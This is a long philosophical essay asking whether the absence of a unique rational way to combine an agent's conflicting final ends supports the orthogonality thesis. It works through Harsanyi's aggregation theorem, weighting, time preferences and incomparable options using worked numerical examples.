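# Does the lack of a unique way to combine conflicting ends support the orthogonality thesis?

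## The orthogonality thesis and the argument from conflicting ends

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it this standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal, or final end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. In Bostrom's deliberately odd examples, a very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as it can.

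Agents like these have one end each. Many agents, including humans, have several ends, which can conflict. Suppose an agent wants to preserve a wetland and to house a growing town, each for its own sake. Some plans serve both ends, but most advance one and set back the other. Before it can act, the agent has to combine its ends into a single ranking of options, which is its merged goal. If rationality does not determine how to combine them, equally rational agents with the same ends could end up with different merged goals. This seems to support Bostrom's thesis. Opponents reply that symmetry, impartiality or consistency leaves only one acceptable way to merge the ends.

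### Possible, likely, or stable under reflection

Bostrom adds three caveats to the thesis. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated motivations. A mind may also need some processing power to connect its motivations with its decisions, and without that connection it hardly "has" them. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, taken literally, "is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

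Read this way, the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal may still be hard in practice, and Armstrong makes a weaker claim about the agents people could build than about the agents that could exist. The case for possibility is strong. Armstrong points out that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that there is some goal for which a rich and determined society could not design an efficient agent, even with a million years to try. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, calls a similar claim the weak form of the thesis. It holds that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it.

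People easily slide from a claim about possibility to one about likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes this slide. It reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose the reading about possibility. These numbers prove little, but the ambiguity is real. Armstrong's own fallback version, on which high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, could be read either way. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a case in which the possibility claim could hold while the likelihood claim fails. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other.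 If so, superintelligent systems might very probably be moral. Dung doubts that moral understanding would bring moral motivation, but he grants that even if such systems were very probably moral, this would be consistent with the letter of Bostrom's thesis, though arguably not with its spirit.

Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis includes the claim that an agent with a strange goal needs no "weird defects of reflectivity" to keep that goal after thinking about it. He gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse a change of goal because it would lead to fewer paperclips. Dung also thinks that a superintelligence could be perfectly able to reconsider its goal and have no motive to change it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, disagrees. It accepts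 that strange minds are possible but predicts that reflection and competition will wear away goals like paperclips, in favor of goals that promote intelligence itself. This is a forecast about which agents win out, and the essay lists findings that would count against it, such as capable models holding on to their literal training targets.

The argument from conflicting ends bears most directly on the reflection reading, because combining one's ends is a kind of reflection. The Gandhi story does not help much here, because Gandhi judges the pill by a goal he already has, while an agent whose ends still conflict does not yet have a single goal by which to judge a proposed way of combining them.

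### Two kinds of rationality

Whether reason constrains how an agent combines conflicting ends depends on what one counts as reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. Structural rationality requires an agent's attitudes to fit together, whatever they are about. Someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this means getting on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike is structurally irrational, whether or not she needs groceries. Substantive rationality requires responding to reasons. A man who bets his life savings on a horse race may have attitudes that fit together perfectly, but he still has strong reasons not to bet. Philosophers dispute the distinction. Some hold that structural rationality is the only kind, and others try to reduce one kind to the other.

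Substantive rationality could rule out an end because of its content. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which Parfit's man could have in full. A philosopher can therefore believe in substantive rationality, and even in objective moral facts, and still accept the orthogonality thesis. Likewise, a rational requirement on how to combine ends would threaten the thesis only if an agent could not break it without becoming less capable.

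The argument from conflicting ends is strongest when rationality means structural rationality. In the usual formal theory of rational choice under uncertainty, a rational agent maximizes expected utility. It scores each outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The theory restricts the form of an agent's preferences but not their content. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that many people take it as an account of choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Christian Tarsney (2025) writes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that maximizing expected utility "is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes".

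A restriction on form can also leave open how an agent should fix a violation. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Most theorists count such circular preferences as incoherent. She can break the circle by reversing any one of the three, but each reversal gives a different ranking: tea, coffee, juice; coffee, juice, tea; or juice, tea, coffee. The ban on circular preferences doesn't favor any of these rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection of this kind by the philosopher Sampson. Some theories derive an agent's reasons from what it would want once it had become coherent. Sampson argues that because there is typically more than one way to become coherent, these theories leave the agent's reasons radically indeterminate.

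### What a utility function records

Conflicting ends are harder to reason about than drinks, because it matters how well each option serves each end. Decision theorists express this with a utility function, which assigns numbers to options to represent a ranking of them and of lotteries over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the construction with three holidays. A traveler likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, with Bangkok in between. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4. Multiplying the first set of numbers by 4 and adding 1 gives the second, and both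 represent the same preferences. In general, if *u* represents a ranking, so does *a* × *u* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, so the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

For this reason, two travelers' numbers have no common unit. Both may give Cardiff 1 and Bangkok 3/4, although one longs for Cardiff and the other finds it the least bad of three dull trips. Their preferences among trips and lotteries don't determine whose gain is larger.

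The argument from conflicting ends carries this point over from separate people to separate ends within one agent. Each end gets its own utility function. To say that an end ranks one option above another is to say that an agent with that end alone would prefer the first. Here is a small case with two ends, A and B, and four options:

| Option | Score for end A | Score for end B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
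| Q | 0 | 10 |
| R | 10 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 2 |

The agent may also choose a chance mixture, such as a fair coin toss between P and Q, which has an expected score of 5 for A and 6 for B. R is as good as P for A and worse for B, while S is as good as Q for A and worse for B. An agent with only these two ends therefore has no reason to pick R or S, which leaves P, Q and mixtures of the two. R and S still belong in the table because a merging rule's ranking of the other options might depend on them.

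The obvious method, adding the scores, can pick a different winner even when neither end has changed. At first P totals 12 and Q totals 10, so P wins. If we multiply all of B's scores by 100, P, Q, R and S score 200, 1,000, 0 and 200 for B. B's ranking stays the same, with Q best, R worst, and P and S level. B's attitude to risk also stays the same, since in both versions a certain P is exactly as good for B as a lottery with a 1/5 chance of Q and a 4/5 chance of R. But P now totals 210 and Q totals 1,000, so Q wins.

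Only the choice of unit causes this problem. Moving the zero by adding 50 to each of B's scores would raise every total by 50 and leave the order unchanged, although it could change the order if the rule multiplied the scores instead of adding them. An agent that wants to add up its ends therefore has to multiply each end's utilities by a weight first, and the separate rankings of A and B do not supply those weights.

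### The argument in steps

The argument does not seem to have a single author. Its parts come from work on coherence, from decision theory and from the debate about AI goals, and one can put them together like this:

1. The agent has two or more final ends, and they conflict: they rank some of its options in opposite ways.
2. To be coherent, the agent must settle the conflict in a single ranking of its options.
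3. More than one such ranking meets every requirement of rationality.
4. No other rational consideration selects one of these rankings over the rest.
5. So the merged goal is arbitrary: something other than the agent's rationality determines which one it has.
6. So rationality does not limit which final goals an agent can have.

Calling the weights "arbitrary" in the fifth step means only that an agent with different weights would not be making a mistake. The weights need not be random, since a designer may have set them or the agent may have acquired them through training or upbringing.

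The second premise is open to doubt because a single ranking of all the options presupposes completeness, the condition that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires this. An agent torn between P and Q might neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking any other requirement. This weaker condition does the argument little harm, since an agent can usually fill such gaps in several ways, and the third premise depends on that freedom.

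The uniqueness replies deny the third premise or the fourth. On one version, rationality requires more than avoiding circular preferences, and only one merged ranking satisfies all its requirements. One likely requirement is anonymity, which means that swapping which end has which ranking leaves the merged goal unchanged. On the other version, rationality permits several rankings, but a consideration such as giving each end an equal say still favors one of them. Anton Geraschenko (2016) raised an early suspicion of this kind in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*. He observed that defenders of the thesis already exclude circular preferences from the space of possible goals, so there may well be further restrictions once an agent understands "things like symmetry". Large spaces can have strict laws. For example, there are infinitely many integers, and none has two distinct prime factorizations.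 Yudkowsky answered that excluding circular preferences does not weaken the thesis, because that exclusion still leaves a paperclip maximizer. Geraschenko named no particular restriction that would rule one out, so he gave only a reason to look for theorems.

Other critics reject the third premise because an agent may already know how much of A it would give up for some of B. Its own attitudes then fix the ranking, without any new axiom. The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that the search for coherence also brings in the ends of other agents, which would make the merged goal much less free than the argument assumes. One can also accept the first five steps and reject the sixth, since freedom in how to combine two given ends does not imply freedom in which ends to have.

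In the four-option case, anyone who replies that there is a unique way to combine the ends must pick out P, Q or one particular mixture of them, and must also show that an agent who chose differently would be irrational. A theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s partly accomplishes the first task. It shows that, under certain conditions, the merged goal is a weighted sum of the ends, but it does not supply the weights.

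## Adding the ends together and what Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved his theorem for the rankings of a society and its members, but the mathematics does not depend on whose rankings they are. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists several possible applications to a single person, such as when she decides on behalf of her future selves or weighs moral theories she is unsure about. Here the members correspond to an agent's final ends, and the society's ranking corresponds to the merged goal.

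### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three conditions. The first is that each end, taken alone, ranks options and lotteries in line with expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four axioms for that theory, which for an agent's preferences come to this:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
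- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, a lottery between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

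The second condition is that the merged ranking obeys the same axioms, including completeness, which is disputed. The third, the Pareto condition, is that if every end ranks one option at least as high as another, the merged goal does too, and if at least one of those ends ranks it higher, so does the merged goal.

If all three hold, there are positive weights *a* and *b* and a constant *c* such that the merged utility of any option is *c* + *a* × (A's utility) + *b* × (B's utility). The constant doesn't affect the ranking. Each additional end adds another weighted term.

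Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove the theorem with a table of utilities, to which they add a row of ones to allow for the constant. For the four-option example the table looks like this:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| End B | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

One column is redundant because S = Q + 4R − 4P. In the top row that is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, in A's row 0 + 40 − 40 = 0, and in B's row 10 + 0 − 8 = 2. Moving 4P to the other side and dividing by five gives a comparison of two lotteries. One gives a 1/5 chance of S and a 4/5 chance of P, and the other gives a 1/5 chance of Q and a 4/5 chance of R. Both have an expected score of 8 for A and 2 for B, so they are equally good by each end. By the Pareto condition, they must then be equally good by the merged goal, so its utilities must also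 satisfy S = Q + 4R − 4P.

That leaves P, Q and R. The merged goal assigns them three utilities, and the formula has three adjustable numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, so some choice of those numbers always fits. Suppose the merged goal gives P a utility of 9, Q 5 and R 8. P and R differ only in B's score, by 2 points, and their merged utilities differ by 1, so *b* is 1/2. Q's utility of 5 then makes *c* zero, and R's utility of 8 makes *a* equal to 0.8. The formula gives S a utility of 1, and so does the redundancy equation: 5 + 32 − 36 = 1. The general proof works the same way. One drops redundant options until no redundant ones are left, fits the weights to the rest, and uses the Pareto condition to show that the same weights fit the dropped options.

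The Pareto condition also requires both weights to be positive. P and S are equally good for B, and P is better for A by 10 points, so the merged goal must rank P above S, and *a* must be positive. P and R are equally good for A, and P is better for B, so *b* must be positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only the part of the condition about indifference, which allows negative weights. Hänni points out that the merged goal could then be the negative of the sum of the ends. A person who disowns a craving might give it a negative weight, but then she hardly wants its object for its own sake.

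The theorem requires the weights to be positive but doesn't restrict them further. With any two positive weights, the weighted sum ranks X at least as high as Y whenever both ends do, and ranks X strictly higher if at least one of those ends does. The sum also obeys the axioms of expected utility. Every pair of positive weights therefore meets all the conditions, including a pair that gives B a millionth of A's weight.

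The proof assumes that the agent already has a merged ranking and derives the weights from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make this explicit with a moral scale on which 0 means that two people both get their worst outcome and 1 means that both get their best. One person's weight is the position on this scale of the outcome that is best for her and worst for the other. In the four-option case, A's weight is the position of R, which gives A 10 and B nothing, between the option that gives both ends 0 and the option that gives both 10. An agent that has not decided how A's gains compare with B's cannot find out from the theorem, because it has not decided where R belongs on the scale.

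### The threshold at 4/9

Only the ratio of the weights matters for the ranking, so we can make them add up to 1 and call A's weight *w* and B's weight 1 − *w*. The four options then have these totals:

- P: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*
- Q: 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 10*w*
- R: 10*w*
- S: 2(1 − *w*) = 2 − 2*w*

P beats Q when 2 + 8*w* is greater than 10 − 10*w*, which means that *w* is greater than 4/9. Switching from Q to P gains A 10 points and costs B 8, and at 4/9 the weighted gain equals the weighted loss. R always totals less than P, by 2(1 − *w*), and S always totals less than Q, by 8(1 − *w*). No positive weights therefore select R or S, although the order of the losing options does depend on the weights:

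| A's weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Q, P, S, R |
| Between 1/6 and 4/9 | Q, P, R, S |
| Between 4/9 and 1/2 | P, Q, R, S |
| Above 1/2 | P, R, Q, S |

These are only four orders, but each value of *w* gives a different merged goal, because agents with different weights rank some lotteries differently even when they put all four options in the same order.

A lottery between P and Q has a total between theirs, so it can be optimal only when P and Q tie. At exactly 4/9, the agent is indifferent between P, Q and every mixture of them, because each totals 50/9, or about 5.6. Any bonus for P or Q alone, however small, breaks the tie.

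The threshold of 4/9 depends on the scale of B's scores, and multiplying them by 100, as before, moves it to 80/81. Equal weights have a definite meaning only after the agent normalizes the two ends, that is, puts them on a common scale.

The version of the theorem without weights doesn't settle how to weigh the ends either, for the same reason. We can write any weighted sum as a plain sum by building each weight into the unit of its end's utility function. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism, while otherwise defending him.

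### Whether the sum is more than a representation

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the theorem as mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that he called it "primarily a representation theorem". The utilities come from preferences among lotteries, and nothing in the theorem connects them with how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility function that is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one of them had all ten units, total well-being would be the same, but total utility would be about 3.2. A society that adds these utilities gives priority to the worse off, so it is not utilitarian.

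John Weymark made the related point that the merged goal is a sum only because we chose utility functions whose expected values track preferences among lotteries. If we replaced each end's expected utility, *u*, with e to the power *u*, the new numbers would rank all the lotteries in the same order and the agent's preferences would be unchanged, but the formula for the merged goal would multiply the ends instead of adding them.

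Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no exact numerical scale. Economists and philosophers could agree that one life went better than another even if there was no fact about how much better. On her view, Harsanyi was settling an ambiguity when he adopted the scale that lotteries provide, not making a mistake, and she calls the Sen-Weymark critique "a semantic storm in a teacup". Fleurbaey and Mongin instead grant Sen a separate measure of well-being. They imagine an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by adding up well-being on that measure, and they assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the separate measure must then agree with the utilities from lotteries, apart from the choice of zero and unit, though their proof still allows unequal weights.

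This dispute matters less for ends within one mind. The argument from conflicting ends is about which merged rankings rationality permits. A ranking stays the same whether we write it as a sum or as a product, so the agent does not have to claim that its totals measure anything.

One difficulty does carry over, because the theorem assumes that each end comes with preferences among lotteries, and an end such as preserving a wetland may not settle them. For example, it may not settle whether saving 50 hectares for certain is better than an even chance of saving 100 or none. The two are equally good if the end's utility is the number of hectares, but if it is the square root of that number, the certain 50 hectares are better, with an expected utility of about 7.1 against 5. When the end doesn't determine which utility function to use, the agent has to choose one as well as a weight, so it has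 more freedom than the theorem suggests.

### Ends that interact

Suppose one coin toss gives ends A and B a score of 10 each on heads and 0 each on tails, while another gives A 10 and B 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each end's expected score is 5 on either toss, so each end ranks the tosses equally. Under the Pareto condition, the merged goal must rank them equally too. It can't rank the first toss higher because both ends could succeed together, or the second higher because one end is sure to succeed.

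This has a moral defense when the ends belong to separate people, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe as ethical individualism, the view that the evaluation of a society should depend only on how things are for its members. There is no such defense for ends in one mind. A person who wants both a family and a career may think that each is worth more with the other, or that having one makes the lack of the other easier to bear. Hänni warns that some wholes may have preferences that none of their parts have, and thinks this is likely when one divides a human mind into subagents.

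The natural reply is to count the combination as a further end. If the person wants the combination for its own sake, she has three ends, and the theorem applies to all three. This keeps the weighted sum but adds a third weight, which the theorem doesn't determine either.

### Ends that carry different beliefs

Harsanyi's proof takes the probabilities as given. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare this to roulette, where everyone uses the same odds, and contrast it with a horse race, where bettors supply their own. They regard cases like the horse race as standard in economics, and the theorem does not hold in those cases.

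Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, studied how to merge rankings that each have their own probabilities and utilities. He found that under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, the only coherent merged rankings are dictatorial, meaning they follow one of the original rankings and ignore the rest. Under the strict Pareto condition, no coherent merged ranking exists. Mongin later noted an exception for original rankings that have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

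The trouble comes from agreement for opposite reasons, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. Suppose our agent could build a levee. In a wet decade it would add 4 points to A's score and take 6 from B's, and in a dry decade it would take 6 from A's and add 4 to B's. Suppose also that A's ranking is based on a 90 percent chance of a wet decade and B's on a 90 percent chance of a dry one. Building the levee then raises each end's expected score by 3 points, so the Pareto condition requires the agent to build it. But if the agent weights the two scores equally, the levee lowers the total by 2 points in either kind of decade.

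*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* avoids the problem by limiting the Pareto condition to choices on which the members' beliefs are identical. The merged utility function is then again a weighted sum, and so is the merged probability. Even this narrower condition can go wrong when people agree about a probability only because each of them lacks something the others know, as *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes.

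Both problems mostly disappear within a single mind. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) gives wars and financial crises in 2060 as examples of events that may have no objective probability, so reasonable people can disagree about how likely they are. A single agent can work out what each end recommends from one set of beliefs, without objective probabilities, and it can pool whatever information its parts hold. The objection still applies to a mind in which each end has its own forecasting system and nothing reconciles the forecasts.

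### Ends that discount time differently

Different time preferences are harder to remove. A belief about rainfall can be wrong, but an end that favors the near future over the far future need not rest on any mistake. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that values both work and play and chooses one of them each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. If the agent simply adds the two, its plans have these values on the first day:

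| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the table is the same, so the agent plays again. It puts off work every day and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If we also require dynamic consistency, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's ranking, then no method with fixed weights works for every set of ends, because it fails when the ends discount time at different rates. Letting the weights depend on what has already happened solves this. After each day the agent multiplies each end's weight by that end's discount factor, so after one day play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. The agent then keeps to its plan, because working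 from then on is worth 2.70 and playing once more before working is worth 2.68.

This objection applies to one mind as much as to a society. It leaves the weighted sum in place at each moment but rules out a single set of weights for all times. Pitis's rule specifies only how the weights should change. It works from any starting weights, so someone still has to choose them. Under the rule, the first day's weights govern the whole future, and Pitis considers this a reason to depart from strict consistency and let their influence fade. The agent would then have to decide how fast it should fade.

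### Whether the merged goal must obey independence

The remaining objection, first raised by the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, is to the axiom of independence. Diamond argued that a society may reasonably prefer tossing a coin for a benefit to handing it to one person. In the four-option case, an agent with this kind of preference would like to toss a coin between P and Q, because the toss gives each end a chance of getting the option that serves it best.

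Under a weighted sum, the toss is never strictly preferred to both options. Peitler and Schlag give a short proof that independence rules out such a preference. Suppose the toss is better than P. P is the same as a toss with P on both sides, so the two tosses differ only on one side, where the first has Q and the second has P. By independence, Q is better than P. But if the toss is also better than Q, the same reasoning makes P better than Q, a contradiction.

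Defenders of independence can object that if the coin lands on Q, the agent has Q for certain. Since it prefers a toss to that, it seems to have a reason to toss again, and then again. Their opponents answer that the agent can remember that the toss gave end A a chance, and that this still matters after the coin has landed on Q. But then Q after a fair toss is a different outcome from Q without one, and once we count the two separately, the agent may satisfy independence after all. It would still violate the Pareto condition as applied to A and B alone, since Q serves each of them equally well with or without a toss. To value the toss, the agent needs a third end, fairness between the other two, and this end needs a weight like any other.

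Fairness is also less compelling within one mind. A person who loses a fair toss still got the chance she was entitled to, but it is hard to see how having had a chance serves the end of preserving the wetland once the wetland is gone. The case for the toss is better if the ends behave like separate agents that could obstruct a merged goal that gives them nothing, but then the agent is settling a bargain, which may call for other rules.

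A weighted sum can choose a compromise plan when there is a good one. The example has none, so the choice jumps between extremes. When A's weight is just above 4/9, A gets 10 points and B gets 2, and when it is just below, A gets nothing. If we add a plan T that scores 7 for A and 8 for B, which is better for both ends than an even toss between P and Q, then T wins whenever A's weight is between 2/9 and 2/3. The only restriction is that a weighted sum never ranks a lottery between two extremes above both of them.

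Someone who still rejects independence for the merged goal can no longer prove that the goal must be a weighted sum. This does not help the view that rationality singles out one merged goal, because the weaker conditions still allow every weighted sum and also allow rankings that favor some lotteries over both of their prizes.

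## Whether the agent already has trade-off rates between its ends

Harsanyi's theorem derives the weights behind a merged ranking from the ranking itself. An agent that already ranks its options by a weighted sum therefore has no weights left to choose, and anyone can try to infer its weights from the agent's choices.

### Reading a weight off choices

An agent that adds up its ends and is indifferent between P and Q must be exactly at the threshold, with a weight of 4/9 on A. If it prefers P, its weight on A is higher, and we can use a lottery to find out how much higher. P is better than S only for A, by 10 points, and Q is better than S only for B, by 8. We offer the agent a choice between Q for certain and a lottery that gives P with probability *q* and S otherwise, and adjust *q* until the agent is indifferent. At that point 10*wq* = 8(1 − *w*), so *w* = 4/(4 + 5*q*). An agent that is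 indifferent when *q* is 0.4 gives A a weight of 2/3. For an agent that prefers Q to P, the same method works with P for certain and a lottery between Q and S.

Pettigrew (2018) describes the general version of this method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He treats it as a way to measure how strongly someone wants things, and he thinks it can give a wrong reading, as a thermometer can. Strong desires show up in hope and disappointment as well as in choices, and sometimes they fail to guide action. An anxious traveler may take a long land route as if a plane crash were likely, although she believes it is extremely unlikely.

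A single choice reveals much less than a series of lotteries. An agent that takes P when it could have had Q may prefer P, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude. The economists' theory of revealed preference leaves out the last possibility because it assumes that preferences are complete. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who takes 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges cost the same. Under the theory, she prefers the first bundle. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the usual defense of the completeness assumption, that people "in the end, make choices", but adds that the statistician Leonard Savage saw how hard it is to tell indifference from a missing preference. An agent can choose without having a preference, as people do when they pick one of two desserts because the waiter is waiting.

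If the agent has a trade-off rate between its ends, only one merged ranking fits everything it wants. This answers the argument from conflicting ends for that agent, but it does so by adding the rate to the agent's attitudes. Another agent could have the same two ends but give end A a weight of 1/3, and nothing so far shows that either agent has made a mistake.

### Comparing ends within one mind

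Comparing two ends in one mind looks easier than comparing two people's ends, because an agent presumably knows what it wants but can't look into someone else's mind. Pettigrew examines a related case, in which a person's values change over time and her present self has to decide on behalf of her past, present and future selves.

His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will value the police job at 10. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α. The police job then totals 3α + 10(1 − α). The conservation job totals 5 at any weight, because her values won't change if she takes it. She should therefore join the police if α is below 5/7. The calculation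 makes sense only if the 3 and the 10 are on the same scale.

Harsanyi proposed finding a common scale through empathy. Someone who knows Ben and Camille well imagines being Ben with one outcome and Camille with another, and asks which she would prefer. Pettigrew allows that this may be easier on average with one's own future selves than with other people. But the comparison is hardest in the cases where people most need it. Someone without children may be unable to judge whether losing her job now would be worse than being a parent whose child has lost a job.

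Finding something that both selves value equally, such as chocolate ice cream, would not fully align their scales, because Aneri never gets the ice cream alone. She gets it as a police officer or as a conservation officer, and her change of values alters what each of those lives is worth to her. At most, the extra value of chocolate over vanilla stays the same, which gives her two selves a common unit but no common zero. She needs both, because her choice affects which values her future self will have. Pettigrew therefore asks her to compare differences. Suppose she now values life as a police officer at 4 with chocolate ice cream and at 3 with vanilla. She might judge that the chocolate version will be worth more to her future self than it is to her now, and that this difference equals the current difference between chocolate and vanilla. Her future self then values the chocolate version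 at 5, and a second judgment of this kind would fix the rest of her future self's scale.

Two ends that an agent has at the same time are easier to compare in one respect. If the agent keeps both ends whichever option it takes, they need only a common unit, because moving either end's zero point changes every option's total equally. The agent can set that unit with one judgment, such as judging that A's gain of 10 points between S and P matters as much as B's gain of 8 between S and Q. But making this judgment means being indifferent between P and Q. It expresses a trade-off rate that the agent already has, so an agent without a rate can't make it.

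An agent that lacks a trade-off rate between its ends cannot find one by examining those ends more closely. Carr makes the same point about moral theories in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. If one theory values only happiness and another values only virtue, neither contains a trade-off rate between the two. Likewise, end A includes nothing about B, so a rate between them has to be a further attitude of the agent that has both.

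A common scale for how strongly the agent wants things would not settle the weights either, because someone can want a thing intensely and still decide it should count for little. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill probably still values integrity above comfort, and the fear merely interferes with how his values guide his actions.

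Pettigrew spends the second half of his book on how to set weights. He rejects nearly all of the supposed rational constraints he examines, and he thinks the few he keeps are closer to moral constraints than to rational ones. He rejects even the rule that a person must weight all her selves equally, since it could alienate her from her own decisions. Instead he offers considerations that people may find useful, such as how many memories, beliefs or values they share with a given self. This advice doesn't carry over directly to ends, which have no memories, but his general view does. Many philosophers agree with Hume that basic values can't be irrational, and Pettigrew thinks that ways of combining them rarely are. This supports the premise that no rational consideration selects one merged ranking over the rest.

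### Leaving the conflict open

Suppose an agent is clear that A's weight is at least 1/3 and at most 2/3, and nothing it wants makes the weight any more precise. The agent need not be uncertain about some exact number. Carr compares an imprecise value to the latitude of Chile, which runs from 17 to 56 degrees south, so any single number would be wrong.

Economists represent such an agent by a set of utility functions instead of one. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. At a weight of 1/3, P totals about 4.7 and Q about 6.7, but at 2/3, P totals about 7.3 and Q about 3.3, so the agent prefers neither.

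The agent isn't indifferent between P and Q either. Suppose P+ is the same as P but scores 3 for B instead of 2. An indifferent agent would now choose P+ over Q. Our agent still has no preference, because Q still wins at a weight of 1/3, by 6.7 to 5.3. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. It closes only once the improved version of P scores 5 for B, because Q then no longer wins at any weight in the range. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* stresses that the failure to compare is between options rather than ends, so an agent with the same two ends can rank one pair of options but not another.

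The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this way of handling conflict in *Hard Choices* (1986). In his example, a man is obliged to repay a debt, so repaying ranks above not repaying, but the obligation leaves open how paying by check compares with paying in cash. That is different from ranking the two equally. Levi denies that a rational agent must always have a single ranking of its values. It often has to act before it has balanced them, and its act only has to be "admissible". Roughly, an option is admissible only if it is best on at least one ranking that the agent has not ruled out. In the four-option case, P and Q pass and R and S fail. Leaving the weight open often does no harm. For example, if the compromise plan T is also available, it is best or tied for best at every weight in the agent's range.

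Ruth Chang also thinks that one option can be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good, but she draws a different conclusion. In a paper also called *Hard Choices*, she imagines someone who finds lemon sorbet neither tastier nor less tasty than apple pie. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie is not tastier than the sorbet, so the sorbet and the original pie were not equally tasty. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because she is the authority on what tastes better to her now. Nor does the lack of a common unit, because no unit measures apple pie against a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly does more for one's well-being.

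Chang concludes that the sorbet and the pie are "on a par". They differ in value, but neither is better, as can happen with two very different student papers that both deserve a B. She prefers this to calling them incomparable because she thinks practical reason can't guide a choice between incomparable options, a claim she defended earlier in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997). People choose careers and places to live as rational agents, so on her view the options must be comparable somehow.

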